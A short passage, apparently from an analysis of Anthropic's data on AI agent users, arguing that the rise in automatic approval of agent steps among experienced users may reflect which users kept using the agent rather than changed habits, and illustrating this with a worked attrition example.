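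Such losses could produce the rise in automatic approval even if no one changed their habits. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 80 approve each step by hand. If all of the 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the automatic approvers will make up 40 percent of the experienced users. The experienced users in Anthropic's data were certainly unusual, since they needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 between 19 September and publication in February. Comparing the early sessions of people who stayed with those of people who left would show how much of the rise came from experience.
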